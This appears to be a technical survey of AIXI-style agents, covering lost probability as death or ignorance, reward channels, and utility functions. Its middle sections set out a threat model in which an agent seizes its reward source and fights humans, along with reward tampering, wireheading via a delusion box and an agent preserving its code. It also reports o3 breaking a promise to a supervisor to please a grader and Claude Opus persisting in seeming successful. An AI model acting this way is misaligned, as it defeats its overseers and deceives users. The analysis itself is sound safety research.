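These results concern certain and immediate death. An agent with non-negative rewards may still accept an early death for a high enough reward, as the recursive agent does when it takes A. If rewards can have either sign, the agent prefers to stop when the best future it can expect is worth less than 0.

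Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [-1, 0] turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. The agent would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, and nobody would have to list forbidden actions. They concede that such an agent would still be dangerous and would need a safe way to end itself.

The proposal also assumes that AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts when its hardware is destroyed. AIXI's definition doesn't require this. A program can keep returning blank percepts after the robot it describes has been crushed. If an agent with negative rewards gave such programs most of the weight, it would gain little from destroying itself.

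### What survival does to the agent's beliefs

AIXI doesn't know its true chance of death and has to rely on ξ. Suppose it considers two environments with the same percepts, each with a weight of 1/2. One is safe, and the other loses a tenth of its probability in every cycle. After n cycles, the history's probability under the risky environment is 0.9^n times its probability under the safe one.

| Cycles survived | Weight of the risky environment | Estimated chance of death in the next cycle |
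|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the environment is in fact risky, the true chance stays at 10%. Martin and colleagues prove a general version. For any risky environment μ, they construct a safe counterpart by dividing the probabilities of the next percept by their sum, so that they add up to 1. On every history, the weight of μ relative to this counterpart never rises, because only the agent's death would favour μ, and the agent can't learn from that.

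They call the result counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect, in which only survivors can collect evidence. The agent still reasons correctly. If a large group of agents were split evenly between the two environments, about 74% of those alive after ten cycles would be in the safe one, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there.

Martin and colleagues also prove that if μ is computable, AIXI's estimate of the lost probability tends to zero along its own history, even when μ is risky. This limit means little in an environment with a constant 10% risk, because the agent has zero chance of surviving forever. But the estimate starts to fall with the first cycle the agent survives.

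The agent does not necessarily conclude that it is immortal. In another example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. An agent with non-negative rewards never jumps, so its history contains no evidence about whether jumping is fatal, and the hypothesis that it is fatal keeps its relative weight. Only an agent that took risks and survived would become confident that it was immortal.

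### Lost probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that AIXI's lost probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short summary of their paper, also says that the death interpretation has not been "sufficiently justified". Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting the lost probability as ignorance instead. On this view, a program that stops producing output has failed to make a prediction, which implies nothing about whether the world continues.

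A semimeasure then represents a set of proper probability distributions, called its core. Each distribution in the core gives every event at least the probability that the semimeasure gives it. For the semimeasures considered here, any way of spreading the probability lost after each history over that history's possible continuations produces a member of the core.

Since the members of the core may disagree about the value of a policy, the agent needs a rule for choosing. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which for these semimeasures equals the lowest expected total reward that any member of the core gives. If the total reward R is never negative, the formula is

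Choquet value = ∫_0^∞ ν(R ≥ b) db

where ν(R ≥ b) is the probability that the total is at least b, however one distributes the lost probability.

Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the agent lives for two cycles. It gets 0.5 in the first cycle and 1 in the second with probability 0.6. The remaining probability of 0.4 is lost. The total reward is certain to be at least b for b up to 0.5, but for b between 0.5 and 1.5 this is assured only with probability 0.6. Integrating these probabilities over b gives 0.5 · 1 + 1 · 0.6 = 1.1. The recursive value is 0.5 + 0.6 · 1, which is also 1.1.

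Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values are equal if the set of rewards is finite, includes 0 and has no negative members. The worst continuation of a history is then to receive 0 forever, which adds the same to the total as receiving nothing. The standard recursive AIXI can therefore be interpreted as planning either for death with a value of 0 or for the worst case under ignorance.

The interpretations lead to different choices when rewards can be negative. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst case for a missing reward is 0, so the earlier option of 0.4 followed by no percept is worth 0.4, and the option of 0.3 twice is worth 0.6. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the lowest possible reward -1, so the options are worth -0.6 - 1 = -1.6 and -0.7 - 0.7 = -1.4. The longer option is worth more in both cases. With a fixed horizon or discount, shifting the whole range changes every worst-case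 value by the same amount, so an agent that uses these values has no reason to seek an early end when its rewards are negative.

The worst-case value also has a computational advantage. When rewards are non-negative, a program can approximate it from below, whether or not 0 is a possible reward. With negative rewards, no program can in general approximate the recursive value from below. Wyeth and Hutter caution that this advantage doesn't directly improve the known results on approximating AIXI, which rely on a weaker kind of computability.

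### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which 0 is not a possible reward. The agent can choose action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2, but action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has weight 2^(-t).

Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives the reward in cycle t with probability 2^(-t), so the recursive value is

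2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3

The recursive agent therefore prefers always choosing action 1. Wyeth and Hutter say only that the Choquet value of always choosing action 2 is higher than 2/3, but we can calculate it from the lowest possible reward, which is 1. The agent gets at least 1 in every cycle, which gives a value of 1. It also gets an extra 1 in each cycle that the percepts reach, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 1/3. The total is 4/3, so action 2 is better under this reading.

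Adding 0 to the set of rewards reverses this preference, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0. The lost probability then goes to histories with zero reward, and the value of always choosing action 2 falls back to 2/3. A designer who uses worst-case values therefore has to choose the lowest reward carefully.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) deliberately use this kind of dependence in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. In their design, the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow rewards as low as -L. Suppose a familiar routine reliably gives 0.9 per cycle, while an untried scheme gives 1 with probability 99% and the lowest possible reward otherwise. If the lowest reward is 0, the scheme's expected reward is 0.99 and the agent tries it. If the lowest reward is -99, the scheme's expected reward is 0.99 - 0.99 = 0 and the agent stays with its routine.

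Squeezing the true rewards between 0.99 and 1 has the same effect if the hypotheses still allow any reward from 0 to 1. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about rescaling, because here only the true rewards change.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands control to a trusted mentor when the best value it can foresee drops to -1 or below, and at random times that become rarer. They prove that it eventually does about as well as its best mentor in almost every cycle. They use a default value of 0 for missing rewards. They expect, but do not prove, that the results also hold for any other default in the range and for an agent that rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

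### Normalising the loss away

The rescaling that Ebtekar and Cohen mention is the oldest remedy, and it goes back to Solomonoff. It divides the probability of each possible percept by the sum of all of them:

ξ_norm(e | h a) = ξ(e | h a) / Σ_{e'} ξ(e' | h a)

In the example with four programs, normalising turns the expected rewards of 4/7 and 1/7 into 4/5 and 1/5, as if the silent program q_4 had never been in the mixture. The normalised probabilities sum to 1, so the iterative and recursive formulas agree again and shifting the rewards is harmless. Leike and Hutter note that, for sequences without actions, normalising never lowers the probability of a sequence, so the usual bounds on prediction errors still hold. A program can no longer approximate the probabilities from below, but it can still compute them in the limit.

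The main drawback of normalising is that the agent ignores any danger that appears only as a loss of probability. If an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise no percept, the agent treats the reward as certain after normalising. This is reckless if a missing percept means death. If it means ignorance, normalising assumes that the missing outcomes would resemble the predicted ones, which is a guess, though not an absurd one.

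There is also more than one way to normalise. Suppose two environments have equal weight. One gives a reward of 1 for certain, and the other gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.2 and no percept with probability 0.8. The mixture gives probability 0.5 to a reward of 1 and 0.1 to a reward of 0, so normalising it yields an expected reward of 5/6. Normalising each environment before mixing them yields 1/2. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability.

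The perilous environment separates the treatments clearly:

| Treatment of the lost probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative value, unlimited lifetime | 1 | 0 | Action 1 |
| Recursive value (death is worth 0) | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Worst case, lowest reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Worst case, lowest reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Normalised | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

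The death reading has the advantage of taking each hypothesis literally. If a program describes a world that ends, the recursive value is the correct expected reward, and the agent needs no special rule for missing predictions. The weakness is that a program may stop producing output for reasons unrelated to the agent's survival.

The ignorance reading avoids that assumption but doesn't explain why the agent should expect the worst. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a normalisation with a philosophical justification. One argument for some pessimism is that an agent can't plan where it has no predictions, so it should expect to do worse there than where it can.

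If the true environment never stops, the choice between treating missing percepts as worthless and normalising them away matters less and less for the actions the agent takes, because the lost probability along its own history tends to zero. This result does not cover the actions the agent avoids. The agent may avoid a good action indefinitely if it treats missing percepts as worthless, or try an action that stops the environment if it normalises them away.

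## Reward as part of the percept

AIXI receives its reward on the same channel as its observations. Each percept e_t = o_t r_t consists of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t, and the agent aims to maximize the (possibly discounted) sum of these rewards. The definition doesn't connect the rewards to anything people want, so that connection has to come from whoever or whatever sends them.

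### What the agent knows about its reward

The agent reads r_t directly from the percept, so it can't be wrong about how much reward it has received. If a trainer means to send 0 but a sticky button sends 1, the reward is 1. The agent doesn't know why it received that reward and has to learn this from experience, just as it learns the effects of its actions.

In the first section's model of two Turing machines, either machine could be the agent. Hutter breaks this symmetry by splitting one machine's input into an observation and a reward. He does so because people will eventually be the environment that the agent communicates with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". People can still learn from the agent, and could even treat part of its output as a reward to themselves, but they don't have to.

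The arrangement is also practical because a trainer can reward good behavior without having to define it, for example by pressing a button after the agent drives well. This is useful because, as Hutter notes, nobody knows the utility function or the agent's environment in advance, except in special cases.

### A reward function that the agent knows

The main alternative gives the agent a function R(s), which assigns a reward to each state s of the world. A chess program, for example, can use the rules to identify winning positions before it has played a move. Such an agent can evaluate any given state, even when it is unsure how to reach a good one.

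AIXI's environments have no states that the agent can see, so R would need a different input. Michael Cohen considers the options in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. If R takes the whole history, its designers have to know what every sequence of actions and observations implies about the world and how good that world would be. If R takes only the latest observation, it can't distinguish between situations that look alike. For example, a dark room looks the same whatever is going on outside. The agent could also raise its reward by controlling what its camera sees.

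Cohen points out that an agent whose reward is a function R of its latest observation can do exactly what AIXI does, if the observation includes the reward and R simply returns it. The agent then knows its simple reward function perfectly but still doesn't know what causes its rewards. So the important question is whether R applies to the world itself or to a message about the world.

In a real machine, even a known reward function is software that something could alter. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that an agent may have an incentive to change the program or its output. Its example is a 1954 experiment in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. Cohen thinks this problem doesn't arise for an agent that plans with a model and already knows its reward function. Such an agent doesn't need to model the function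 as part of the world, and if its model contains no way to change the function, it won't try to. It may still tamper with the function's input.

### What else the channel assumes

The designer fixes the set of possible percepts before the first cycle, so a sensor added later has to send its data using those percepts. Hutter encodes them so that no percept's code is the beginning of another's, which lets the agent always tell where each percept ends. If the codes are 0, 10 and 11, the bits 01011 can only mean 0, 10, 11. The agent can also tell which part of each percept is the reward.

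The agent remembers its history perfectly and has no way to doubt that memory. A program in ξ may describe a laboratory where engineers falsify robots' logs, but the program keeps its weight only if it outputs every percept exactly as it appears in the agent's history.

The last assumption, introduced in the first section as a boundary, is that the environment can affect AIXI only through percepts. No program in ξ can describe an event that changes how AIXI adds up its rewards or gives it a different goal, and AIXI has no action that would do so either. It can therefore get more reward than its trainers intended only by changing the percepts it receives.

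### Two explanations of the same rewards

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a thought experiment about this. A magic box correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction between 0 and 1 of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Because the box is always correct, anything that goes wrong must have a cause other than a misjudgment of how good the world is.

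At least two hypotheses explain the agent's rewards:

- The distal hypothesis, ν_dist: the reward is the number on the box.
- The proximal hypothesis, ν_prox: the reward is the number that the camera sees.

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses give the same probability to every percept so far. AIXI's mixture contains both if they are computable, and the ratio of their posterior weights stays where it started:

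w(ν_prox | h) / w(ν_dist | h) = 2^(K(ν_dist) - K(ν_prox))

The agent can tell the hypotheses apart by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6. The agent will receive a reward of 1, which rules out ν_dist. No test in this set-up can rule out ν_prox, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, conclude that an agent may decide that sending the reward was itself what pleased people, and that "no observation can refute that".

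Whether the test is worth its cost depends on the prior and the horizon, as in the earlier example with two levers. Suppose that ordinary work earns 0.6 per cycle under both hypotheses and that putting up the paper costs one cycle's reward. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Let p be the weight of ν_prox, 1 - p the weight of ν_dist, and m the number of cycles left. Testing is worth

(m - 1) · (p · 1 + (1 - p) · 0.6)

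and not testing is worth 0.6m. The agent should therefore test if m - 1 is greater than 1.5/p.

| Extra bits needed to describe ν_prox | Weight of ν_prox | Cycles needed to make the test worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | About 1,540 |
| 30 | About 10^(-9) | About 1.6 billion |
| 40 | About 10^(-12) | About 1.6 trillion |

Hutter's agent, which has a lifetime of about four billion cycles, would run the test in the first three cases. The calculation leaves out what people would do when they found the paper.

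One of the podcast's hosts suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this only produces a slightly longer proximal hypothesis. If a button marks the false rewards, the new hypothesis is that the reward equals what the camera records unless someone is pressing the button. Repeating this in different ways might eventually make every such hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like people to study whether this could work.

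### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Cohen and colleagues use this ambiguity to argue that a sufficiently advanced agent that plans for the long term in an unknown environment would take control of the source of its reward. Cohen expects the agent to kill everyone in the process. The argument has six premises, which the table compares with AIXI.

| Premise | Does it hold for AIXI? |
|---|---|
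| 1. The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | Yes, because ξ includes every computable environment |
| 2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Yes, through expectimax |
| 3. The agent has no large bias against the proximal hypothesis | Depends on the universal machine |
| 4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little | Depends on the environment and the horizon |
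| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Depends on the environment and the set of actions |
| 6. The agent will probably beat a weaker player in any game it is possible to win | Likely in many games, but no theorem guarantees it |

**Generating hypotheses.** Cohen's example is an agent that talks with a depressed patient. It could hardly do better than a human therapist without forming equally good hypotheses about the causes of the depression. A critic can object that an agent might earn a lot of reward without ever considering where reward comes from, as a chess agent does by simply trying to win. Cohen answers with an agent that faces one new video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game finding out what earns reward. The reply is convincing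 for tasks where the goal is unclear at the start, but in many useful tasks the goal is clear from the start.

The premise that the agent learns rationally can fail, and Cohen has designed an agent for which it does. The agent considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward. For a plan unlike anything it has tried, some model will predict disaster, so the agent does not tamper with the camera. Training that keeps an agent close to an imitation of people might have a similar effect. Cohen replies that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will tend to produce rational learners unless designers deliberately avoid them, and that staying close to human behaviour will become less useful once agents outperform people.

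Cohen concedes that an agent which has only ever seen chessboards would be biased against the proximal hypothesis, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is much simpler than a description of Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result. But an agent that works in the real world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. For AIXI, it might even be simpler than the distal hypothesis. A program that simulates the box, the camera and the wiring already produces the proximal reward, while the distal hypothesis needs an extra rule for cases where the camera sees something else.

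An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little reason to test which hypothesis about its reward is right, because even a short experiment uses up much of the time that matters to it. Hiding the rewards from the agent also prevents the test. It would then maximise the reward it would have received, with no way to find out which hypothesis is right. Cohen admits that the possibility of a test should have been a separate premise in the original argument. Without a test, the agent would maximise a weighted average, so it would guard a piece of paper with a 1 on it and also try to improve the world. Cohen still expects the premise to hold for most advanced agents, because developers will want long horizons and continual learning, and because people are unlikely to foresee every easy experiment a very capable agent could devise.

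Physical confinement is the best candidate for a theoretical argument that an agent could not gain enough power to secure its reward channel permanently. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes BoMAI, an agent based on AIXI. In Cohen's account, BoMAI and a human operator stay sealed in a room for a whole episode, and the agent counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so it gains no reward from affecting the outside world afterward. Cohen thinks the design could work but expects few developers to accept the inconvenience unless a law requires it. Confinement also limits what the agent can do, because all its useful output has to pass through the operator's mind.

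The agent would compete with people for resources such as energy, which people need to grow food and the agent would use to protect its reward. Cohen's agent never has enough protection. It might even build defences against comets, because raising the probability of permanent maximum reward from 1 - 10^(-6) to 1 - 10^(-7) is still an improvement.

Cohen argues that the agent would go so far because a smaller intervention, such as putting up a piece of paper or altering a few lines of code, would bring high reward only briefly before people noticed and switched it off. This assumes that the agent prefers continuing to stopping, which depends on its reward range, as the previous section explained. The hosts also asked whether other advanced agents could hold it back. Cohen replied that those agents would want to secure their own rewards, so the first agent could offer to secure everyone's,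 and they would have no reason to refuse. This reply assumes that the other agents also satisfy the earlier premises. An agent that counts only the next few rewards might have little interest in the offer.

The premises contain words like "probably" and "likely", and Cohen puts deliberately optimistic numbers on these doubts. Cohen assigns a 40% chance that the premise about rational learning fails for at least 40% of very advanced agents, in a world where at least ten groups run such agents without trying to avoid the problem. For the premise about winning games, Cohen assigns only a 5% chance that it fails for even 1% of them. After adding every other route to safety considered in the essay, including laws and enforcement, Cohen still puts the risk of catastrophe at 39% or more. These are personal judgements, and a reader who doubts that agents will plan far ahead could reasonably reach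 a much lower figure.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* says that AIXI eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking", citing 2011 work by Ring and Orseau (the next section describes their delusion box). That claim is too strong to cover every version of AIXI. The bad priors from earlier sections could put a high weight on an environment where touching the camera means zero reward forever, and an agent with such a prior might never try touching it. Nobody would choose that prior for safety, though, since priors of this kind can also stop the agent from learning useful things. Wyeth and Hutter take the danger seriously enough to look for a more general agent whose users can specify its goal.

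### Whether trained systems pursue reward

AIXI maximises reward because its formula contains the sum of rewards. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no such formula. The training algorithm uses rewards to adjust the network's parameters, and the finished network may never represent reward at all. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that training doesn't by default produce "reward optimizers", defined as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. A later note limits the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a model of the world, so the essay's argument doesn't cover AIXI.

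Cohen disagrees, arguing that an agent can't become extremely good at collecting reward in many kinds of situations without trying to. The podcast's hosts offered evolution as a counterexample, since it selects for having descendants but most people don't try to have as many as possible. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and responds only to events that have happened. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations before they arise.

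Part of the disagreement is about words. Cohen would say that a chess agent believes reward comes from winning, while others would say it just wants to win, and Cohen accepts that the two descriptions mean the same thing. The substantive disagreement is about what the agent does when getting the reward and doing the task require different actions.

Good performance in training can't answer that question. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that an AI that pursues reward, one with a collection of context-dependent habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all do very well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, but that the same is true of several related motivations. Researchers studying a trained model are in much the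 same position as the agent with the magic box, because several explanations fit the same behaviour.

The most direct evidence so far comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to give models different beliefs about what their grader rewards. In one test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run focused on capabilities, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. Apollo Research reports 40% and 24% for an earlier version from the same training run, which suggests that the training made the model more sensitive to the grader.

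This is evidence against the view that reward plays no part in what trained models aim for. It is weaker evidence for Cohen's prediction, because adapting to a grader's preferences is very different from seizing control of the grader. The o3 result also comes from an unusual stage of development. According to *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, which discusses related experiments, the capabilities-focused run took place before any safety training.

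Other behaviour looks less like the pursuit of a goal. A contributor to the forum discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* complains that Anthropic's Claude Opus keeps trying to look successful even when its user dislikes this. The model readily agrees that the user would prefer it to stop, but carries on. The contributor compares this to "an overpowering urge", because a model trying to satisfy the user, or even to appear to, would have changed its behaviour.

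## Utility functions in place of reward

AIXI's only goal is to maximise its sum of rewards. A designer who wants an agent to pursue something other than the rewards it receives can keep the mixture ξ and expectimax and change only the quantity to maximise. The benefit of this change depends on how many goals a sum of rewards can already express.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis: one can describe every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They start with preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories, and consider five conditions:

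1. **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one is better or both are equally good.
2. **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. **Break-even points:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. (The usual name is continuity, which has another meaning below.)
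5. **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a factor γ from 0 to 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the histories.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. They hold exactly when some utility function u ranks lotteries by its expected value. Bowling and colleagues note that this already yields a reward for each new step:

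r = u(h a e) - u(h)

Over a lifetime these differences cancel in pairs, so their sum is the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition removes that dependence. All five hold exactly when there are a reward r(s) and a discount γ(s), both depending only on the step s, such that

u(s h) = r(s) + γ(s) · u(h)

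where s h is the history h with s placed in front, and the empty history has utility 0.

Suppose someone wants exactly one chocolate bar in two cycles. In the second cycle, the better percept is "nothing" if the first brought a bar, and a bar if it didn't. A memoryless reward, which depends only on the latest step, can't express both preferences, whatever the discount. A reward of 1 for the first bar and -1 for the second expresses the goal, but the sender has to remember the first cycle. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that memoryless rewards can't express some tasks, and gives efficient algorithms for finding such a reward when one exists.

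Some goals violate independence, so no utility function represents them. Suppose, for illustration, that a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible while keeping expected accidents at or below 0.1. Plan A gives 1 trip and 0.1 accidents, and plan B gives 3 trips and 0.2 accidents, so the firm must choose A. If a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead or the taxis stay parked, B gives 1.5 trips and 0.1 accidents on average, which meets the limit and beats A's 0.5 trips. The firm now prefers B, and this reversal violates independence.

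Wyeth and Hutter remark that results of this kind typically rest on Markov assumptions that AIXI's setting lacks. Bowling and colleagues let the environment depend on the whole history and require only the reward to be Markov. AIXI doesn't require even the reward to be Markov, because whoever sends it can calculate it from anything they know. A reward sum therefore excludes few goals that meet the first four conditions, provided that a reliable sender does the calculation. AIXI still maximises whatever number it receives, whereas an agent with a utility function does the calculation itself.

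### A utility for every history

The essay *Universal agents and utility functions* replaces AIXI's reward sum with a function u of all actions and percepts:

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} u(a_1 e_1 ... a_m e_m) · ξ(e_{1:m} || a_{1:m})

Percepts no longer need to contain rewards. If they do, and the utility function u adds them up, the agent is the same as AIXI, except that past rewards can affect its choices when the sequence of percepts can end.

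Wyeth and Hutter define utility-based AIXI for an unlimited lifetime. Their u gives a non-negative number to every infinite history and to every finite one, since the percepts may stop. The value of a policy is

V^π_{ν,u} = Σ_h P(h) · u(h) + the contribution of the histories that never stop

where P(h) is the probability that π and ν produce h and then nothing more. The second term averages u over the infinite histories in the same way. The agent follows a policy that maximises this value under ξ.

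The designer has to decide what a finite history is worth. Assigning it the lowest utility of any of its continuations gives the Choquet value from the section on environments that stop. A designer could instead rate "finished the job, then stopped" above every way of carrying on, but no Choquet value corresponds to that choice.

For a best policy to be certain to exist, Wyeth and Hutter require u to be continuous. Along any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities that are still possible must converge to the utility of that history. Suppose u is 2^(-t) if the first bar arrives in cycle t, and 0 if none ever does. After n cycles without a bar, the utility can't exceed 2^(-(n+1)), so u is continuous. If u is 1 for a bar at any time and 0 for none, both values remain possible however long the agent has waited, so u is not continuous. The button with reward 1 - 1/t fails for the same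 reason. (A discontinuous utility may still have a best policy in a particular environment.)

The existence proof is the compactness argument from the section on horizons. Because there are finitely many actions and percepts, continuity also implies that for every ε there is one cycle after which nothing can change the utility by more than ε. A designer who gives up rewards therefore still has to choose something like a horizon. A goal such as "never cause an accident" isn't continuous if late accidents count as much as early ones.

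For non-negative rewards, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below. Wyeth and Hutter extend this result to general utilities, provided that u is continuous, a program can approximate both u and the probabilities of histories from below, and the utility of each finite history equals the lowest utility among its continuations. As the program finds more probability for longer histories, it moves that probability from a history to its continuations, which never have lower utility, so the estimate never falls. A program can also approximate the optimal value from below by evaluating many policies in parallel and keeping the highest estimate so far.

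This can fail when stopping is worth more than continuing. Let u be 1 if no percept ever arrives and 0 otherwise. The value is then 1 minus the probability of a first percept, so as estimates of that probability rise, estimates of the value fall.

### The delusion box

Changing an agent's goal doesn't necessarily make it pursue outcomes in the world. Ring and Orseau (2011) test this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a delusion box, a device between the environment and the agent's sensors. In each cycle the agent sends an ordinary action to the environment and a small program d to the box. The environment returns an observation o, and the agent receives d(o). At first d leaves observations unchanged.

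They compare four agents, each of which assigns a utility to the history in every cycle and plans by expectimax.

| Agent | Utility in cycle k | Cycles that count | Keeps using the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward r_k | The next m, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if the observations meet the goal in cycle k, which can happen once | All, halving with each cycle of delay | Yes |
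| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction of the percept | The next m, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | -ξ(e_{1:k} \|\| a_{1:k}) | Only the one m cycles ahead | No |

The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to set its reward to 1 in every cycle. If it assigns probability p to the box existing, it expects a reward of at least p per cycle from using it. If it doesn't use the box, it expects at most p · r̄ + (1 - p), where r̄ is the average reward it would earn without using the box in a world that has one. It therefore uses the box once p is above 1/(2 - r̄), which is about 0.71 when r̄ is 0.6.

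The goal-seeking agent uses the box because faking success is faster than achieving it. If three false observations satisfy the goal and actually achieving it takes ten cycles, the utilities are 2^(-3) and 2^(-10), so a probability of 1/128 that the box exists is enough. The prediction-seeking agent feeds itself a sequence that it can predict perfectly. Both agents replace their observations and so lose information about the real environment, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can alter the reward and leave the rest of the percept intact.

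Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" and "arguments", not as theorems. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident that the box exists, but as earlier sections showed, a Bayes-optimal agent may never explore that much.

They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which AIXI's definition doesn't allow. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, because the box gives it maximum reward as long as it can program the box, so it only needs to survive.

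### Agents that seek knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to minimize ξ(e_{1:k} || a_{1:k}), the total weight of the programs that fit the history, so it seeks percepts that rule out as many programs as possible. The delusion box doesn't help, because the agent wrote the box's program and learns nothing from its output.

In the earlier example with two levers, pulling A leaves the remaining weight at 1. Pulling B rules out one of the two environments. The remaining weight is then 0.3 with probability 0.3 or 0.7 with probability 0.7, which averages 0.58. The agent pulls B, even if it then receives no future reward.

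Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the most suitable basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one that behaves as designed. Their argument against the box strictly applies only to a version that knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

With this formula, as with bonuses for improbable percepts, the agent can keep pulling a lever indefinitely because it displays random symbols. The box doesn't show this weakness. If each pull shows a random bit, ten pulls reduce the weight of the programs that fit the history to about a thousandth, far lower than lever B can reduce it.

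The agent's plans can also change over time if it counts only the cycle m steps ahead, because that cycle moves forward with each step. If the final cycle is fixed, the agent is a special case of the general definition, with u = 1 - ξ(e_{1:m} || a_{1:m}) to keep the utility non-negative.

### Learning the utility function

Designers often can't write down what they want in advance, which is one attraction of rewards. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, keeps this advantage by giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions u_i and a rule P(u_i | h) for judging them by the evidence in a history. The agent maximises the expected value of

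u(h_{1:m}) = Σ_i P(u_i | h_{1:m}) · u_i(h_{1:m})

This sum is itself a utility function on histories. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to "bring tea" and "bring coffee". If it brings tea without asking, the utility is 0.5. Asking first lowers the utility by 0.1 but lets the robot bring the right drink, for a total of 0.9. It asks because the answer will change the weights in the final history.

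Dewey argues that the agent would have no reason to falsify its sensors, because a well-designed utility function takes their reliability into account and the history contains evidence of the tampering. He adds that if P obeys the laws of probability, the agent can't deliberately make an easy utility function more probable.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can go wrong. In their model the agent takes one action, reaches a state of the world and receives one reward as evidence about the true utility function. The agent plays chess and considers two functions:

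| Utility function | Prior weight | Neutral result | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_1 (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | -1 |
| u_2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Under the prior, losing has an expected utility of 2/3 · (-1) + 1/3 · 1 = -1/3, so the agent should prefer the neutral result. But it can choose evidence that makes its goal easy by losing and also setting its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only u_2 gives 1 for a loss, so the agent becomes certain of u_2 and rates the outcome at 1.

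This doesn't contradict Dewey's claim, because the agent's beliefs are inconsistent. It predicts rewards knowing that the altered sensor will report 1, but interprets them as if that report were genuine. Dewey's guarantee requires one consistent set of beliefs for both prediction and interpretation, and most of the work is in specifying those beliefs.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy restricts the agent's actions. Let B(r | s) be the probability with which the agent predicts reward r in state s, and C(r | s) the probability it should have if the reward honestly reports the unknown utility. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree in every state that might result. Its expected belief about each utility function then stays at the prior:

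Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u)

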